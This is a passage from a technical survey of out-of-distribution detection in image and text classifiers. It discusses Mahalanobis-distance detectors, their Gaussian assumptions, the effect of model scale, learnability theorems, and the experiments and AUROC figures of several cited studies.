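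Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. ID features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD features with mean 2 and variance 1. The detector models the ID features as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The correct value, $\mu=0$, gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because the detector also flags very negative ID inputs, in a range where there are hardly any OOD inputs. Setting $\mu=-2$ makes the fit much worse but raises AUROC to 92.1%, which is practically the best possible.

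The wrong mean helps only because the OOD inputs lie on the positive side. If their mean were −2, the same model would have an AUROC of 14.5%. A deliberately bad fit is therefore no safer than a good one, and choosing between them again requires knowing something about the OOD inputs.

### Confidence scores, outliers and larger models

Using the classifier's confidence instead does not avoid the overlap, since the logits are computed from the same features. Confidence can also be low because an input is ambiguous, even if it is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

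The language example is less convincing. A BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the OOD sentence pairs, which came from image captions. But those pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so a good model should be able to label them correctly. Accepting them is a mistake only if the user wants to reject a new style of text that the model can still label correctly.

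Outlier exposure has a related drawback. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most OOD sets, though not for MNIST's handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images that the network should still classify, such as familiar classes from other sources or with added noise and blur.

Adding an explicit "anything else" class is a more direct remedy, but its success depends on which examples represent that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. The network identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

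The overlap shrank slowly as models grew. The largest of the twelve networks was a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2 on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, its linear oracle still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. Scale had not solved the problem. But an AUROC close to 95% would be excellent for a real detector, so at that size most of the room for improvement lay in using the features better.

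### How far the argument reaches

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) partly supports the view that detectors work well on many benchmarks. An EVA02-L network had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on existing OOD sets, using the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each dataset. Removing contaminated images from 11 such sets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some of the apparent failures were errors in the test data.

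The same network had an FPR95 of 65.0% on the new benchmark, whose OOD images come from ImageNet's validation set. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of network and detector was 64.4%. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, so a detector can be among the best and still miss most of the OOD inputs. Good benchmark results show that OOD features often lie far from ID ones, but how often depends on the benchmark's choice of images.

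Richer pretraining is a better answer to the car-and-truck example, because a network trained on many other images may keep the features that distinguish dogs from trucks. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. In their comparison of 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K. However, ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

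Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this reply on newer models. They compared two detectors that use no class labels, keeping the pretrained networks frozen. One measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian. The other, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model trained on the features to measure how typical each input is of its surroundings. Across 59 combinations of network and task, in images and text, both detectors generally improved with stronger networks, and the gap between them nearly disappeared. With a frozen DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100, a hard near-OOD task.

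Barkley and colleagues distinguish fit from detection when they explain the improvement. As the DINOv3 networks grew, the Mahalanobis scores of ID images spread out more, but those of OOD images moved away faster. From this, they conclude that stronger networks "do not simply make the data more Gaussian". Some widening is expected anyway, because larger networks have more features and the squared distance sums over all of them. The movement of the OOD scores relative to the ID scores matters more, because it directly determines AUROC.

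A third response is to use the relative Mahalanobis distance, which removes some of the irrelevant directions without any OOD data. Ren and colleagues studied a network that classifies DNA sequences. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance's AUROC rose during training and ended at 69.0%. The later features evidently still contained a useful signal that the plain distance obscured.

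This fix does not always work. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that the relative distance and ViM gave vision transformers little or no improvement over the plain distance, and sometimes made detection worse. Using OOD data to select components still worked better than either method. The relative distance also cannot separate inputs whose features are identical.

### When detection is learnable

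In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to ask whether a single algorithm, given enough ID data, can approach the best achievable performance for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection. They prove that this is impossible if the collection contains all pairs, because some pairs overlap, and that it can be impossible under some conditions even without overlap. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

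Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive results by adding assumptions. They call detection uniformly learnable if one can state in advance how many training examples are enough for every distribution in the collection, and non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good answer but may need far more examples for some distributions than for others.

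| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions | No | No |
| The regions are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| Separate regions, and either density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| Separate regions, convex ID region | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
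| Separate regions, convex ID region, ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Detection can fail even when ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions, because the regions can be interleaved. Suppose a line is cut into a million short intervals with tiny gaps between them, and half the intervals, chosen at random, are ID while the rest are OOD. A thousand training examples fall in at most a thousand intervals, so the detector can only guess about the others. The same problem arises with any larger training set if the intervals are short enough.

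A minimum gap between the ID and OOD regions removes this difficulty. If they are more than a distance $\tau$ apart, any input within $\tau$ of a training example must be ID, whether or not the classes are Gaussian. Garov and Chaudhuri's proposed algorithm accepts only inputs that cannot be OOD under the assumptions, so in this case it becomes a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold $\tau$.

Taken literally, the Gaussian assumption conflicts with these conditions. A Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix has positive density everywhere, so exactly Gaussian ID features would overlap with any OOD features. The overlap may be far too small to matter, depending on where the OOD features lie. The theorems also do not guarantee a gap between ID and OOD features in a trained network, where feature collapse can still occur.

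### Why a detector can work when its assumption fails

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, so a detector doesn't need the right density to score well. Squaring every distance or taking its logarithm changes the implied density but not AUROC.

Conversely, a detector can separate ID from OOD inputs perfectly even when a Gaussian fits the ID features poorly. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1 for ID inputs and between 2 and 3 for OOD inputs. A Gaussian describes the ID values poorly because they have no tails and no central peak. But every OOD value lies farther from the ID mean than every ID value, so distance from the mean gives an AUROC of 100%.

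Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, looked for a similar explanation in trained networks. They considered the shared-covariance assumption implausible. A softmax classifier relies largely on the direction of a feature vector, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. Classes that stretch in different directions can't share a covariance matrix. Yet the detector worked very well on the networks of the time.

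They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split the principal components of its 512 features into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. A simple classifier that used only the first nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With the other 503 it reached 20.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The table gives AUROC with house-number images as the OOD set, for the usual distance to the nearest class and for a class-free version that fits one Gaussian to all the training features.

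| Components | Nearest class | Class-free |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | Not reported |

The components that were almost useless for classification were enough to detect house numbers, which varied more than CIFAR-10 images along these low-variance directions. The Mahalanobis distance gives such deviations a large weight. Euclidean distance from the mean does not, and its AUROC was only 89.33%. The shared-covariance assumption can therefore fail badly in the few directions that separate the classes without making detection much worse, because most of the signal for detection is in the other directions.

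Lee and colleagues justified the detector by assuming that each class is Gaussian. The class-free result undermines that justification, because ignoring the classes made no difference here even though a single Gaussian is the wrong model for ten well-separated clusters.

The class-free score did better than the original in some tests and worse in others. Kamoi and Kobayashi also combined scores from several layers, tuning the combination on images of house numbers before testing it on other OOD sets. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the class-free version reached 85.1% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 58.4% for the original. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the original reached 98.4% on indoor and outdoor scenes, compared with 93.0% for the class-free version.

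Low-variance directions are not always the most useful. Ren and colleagues found the signal for detecting CIFAR-10 images in the high-variance directions of a CIFAR-100 network, and Li and colleagues improved detection on ImageNet-OOD by moving towards Euclidean distance, which did worse in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. The house numbers in that experiment look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, while the OOD images in the other two studies resemble the training data more closely. The covariance matrix helps when unfamiliar inputs deviate in directions where familiar ones hardly vary, which can happen whether or not the classes are Gaussian.
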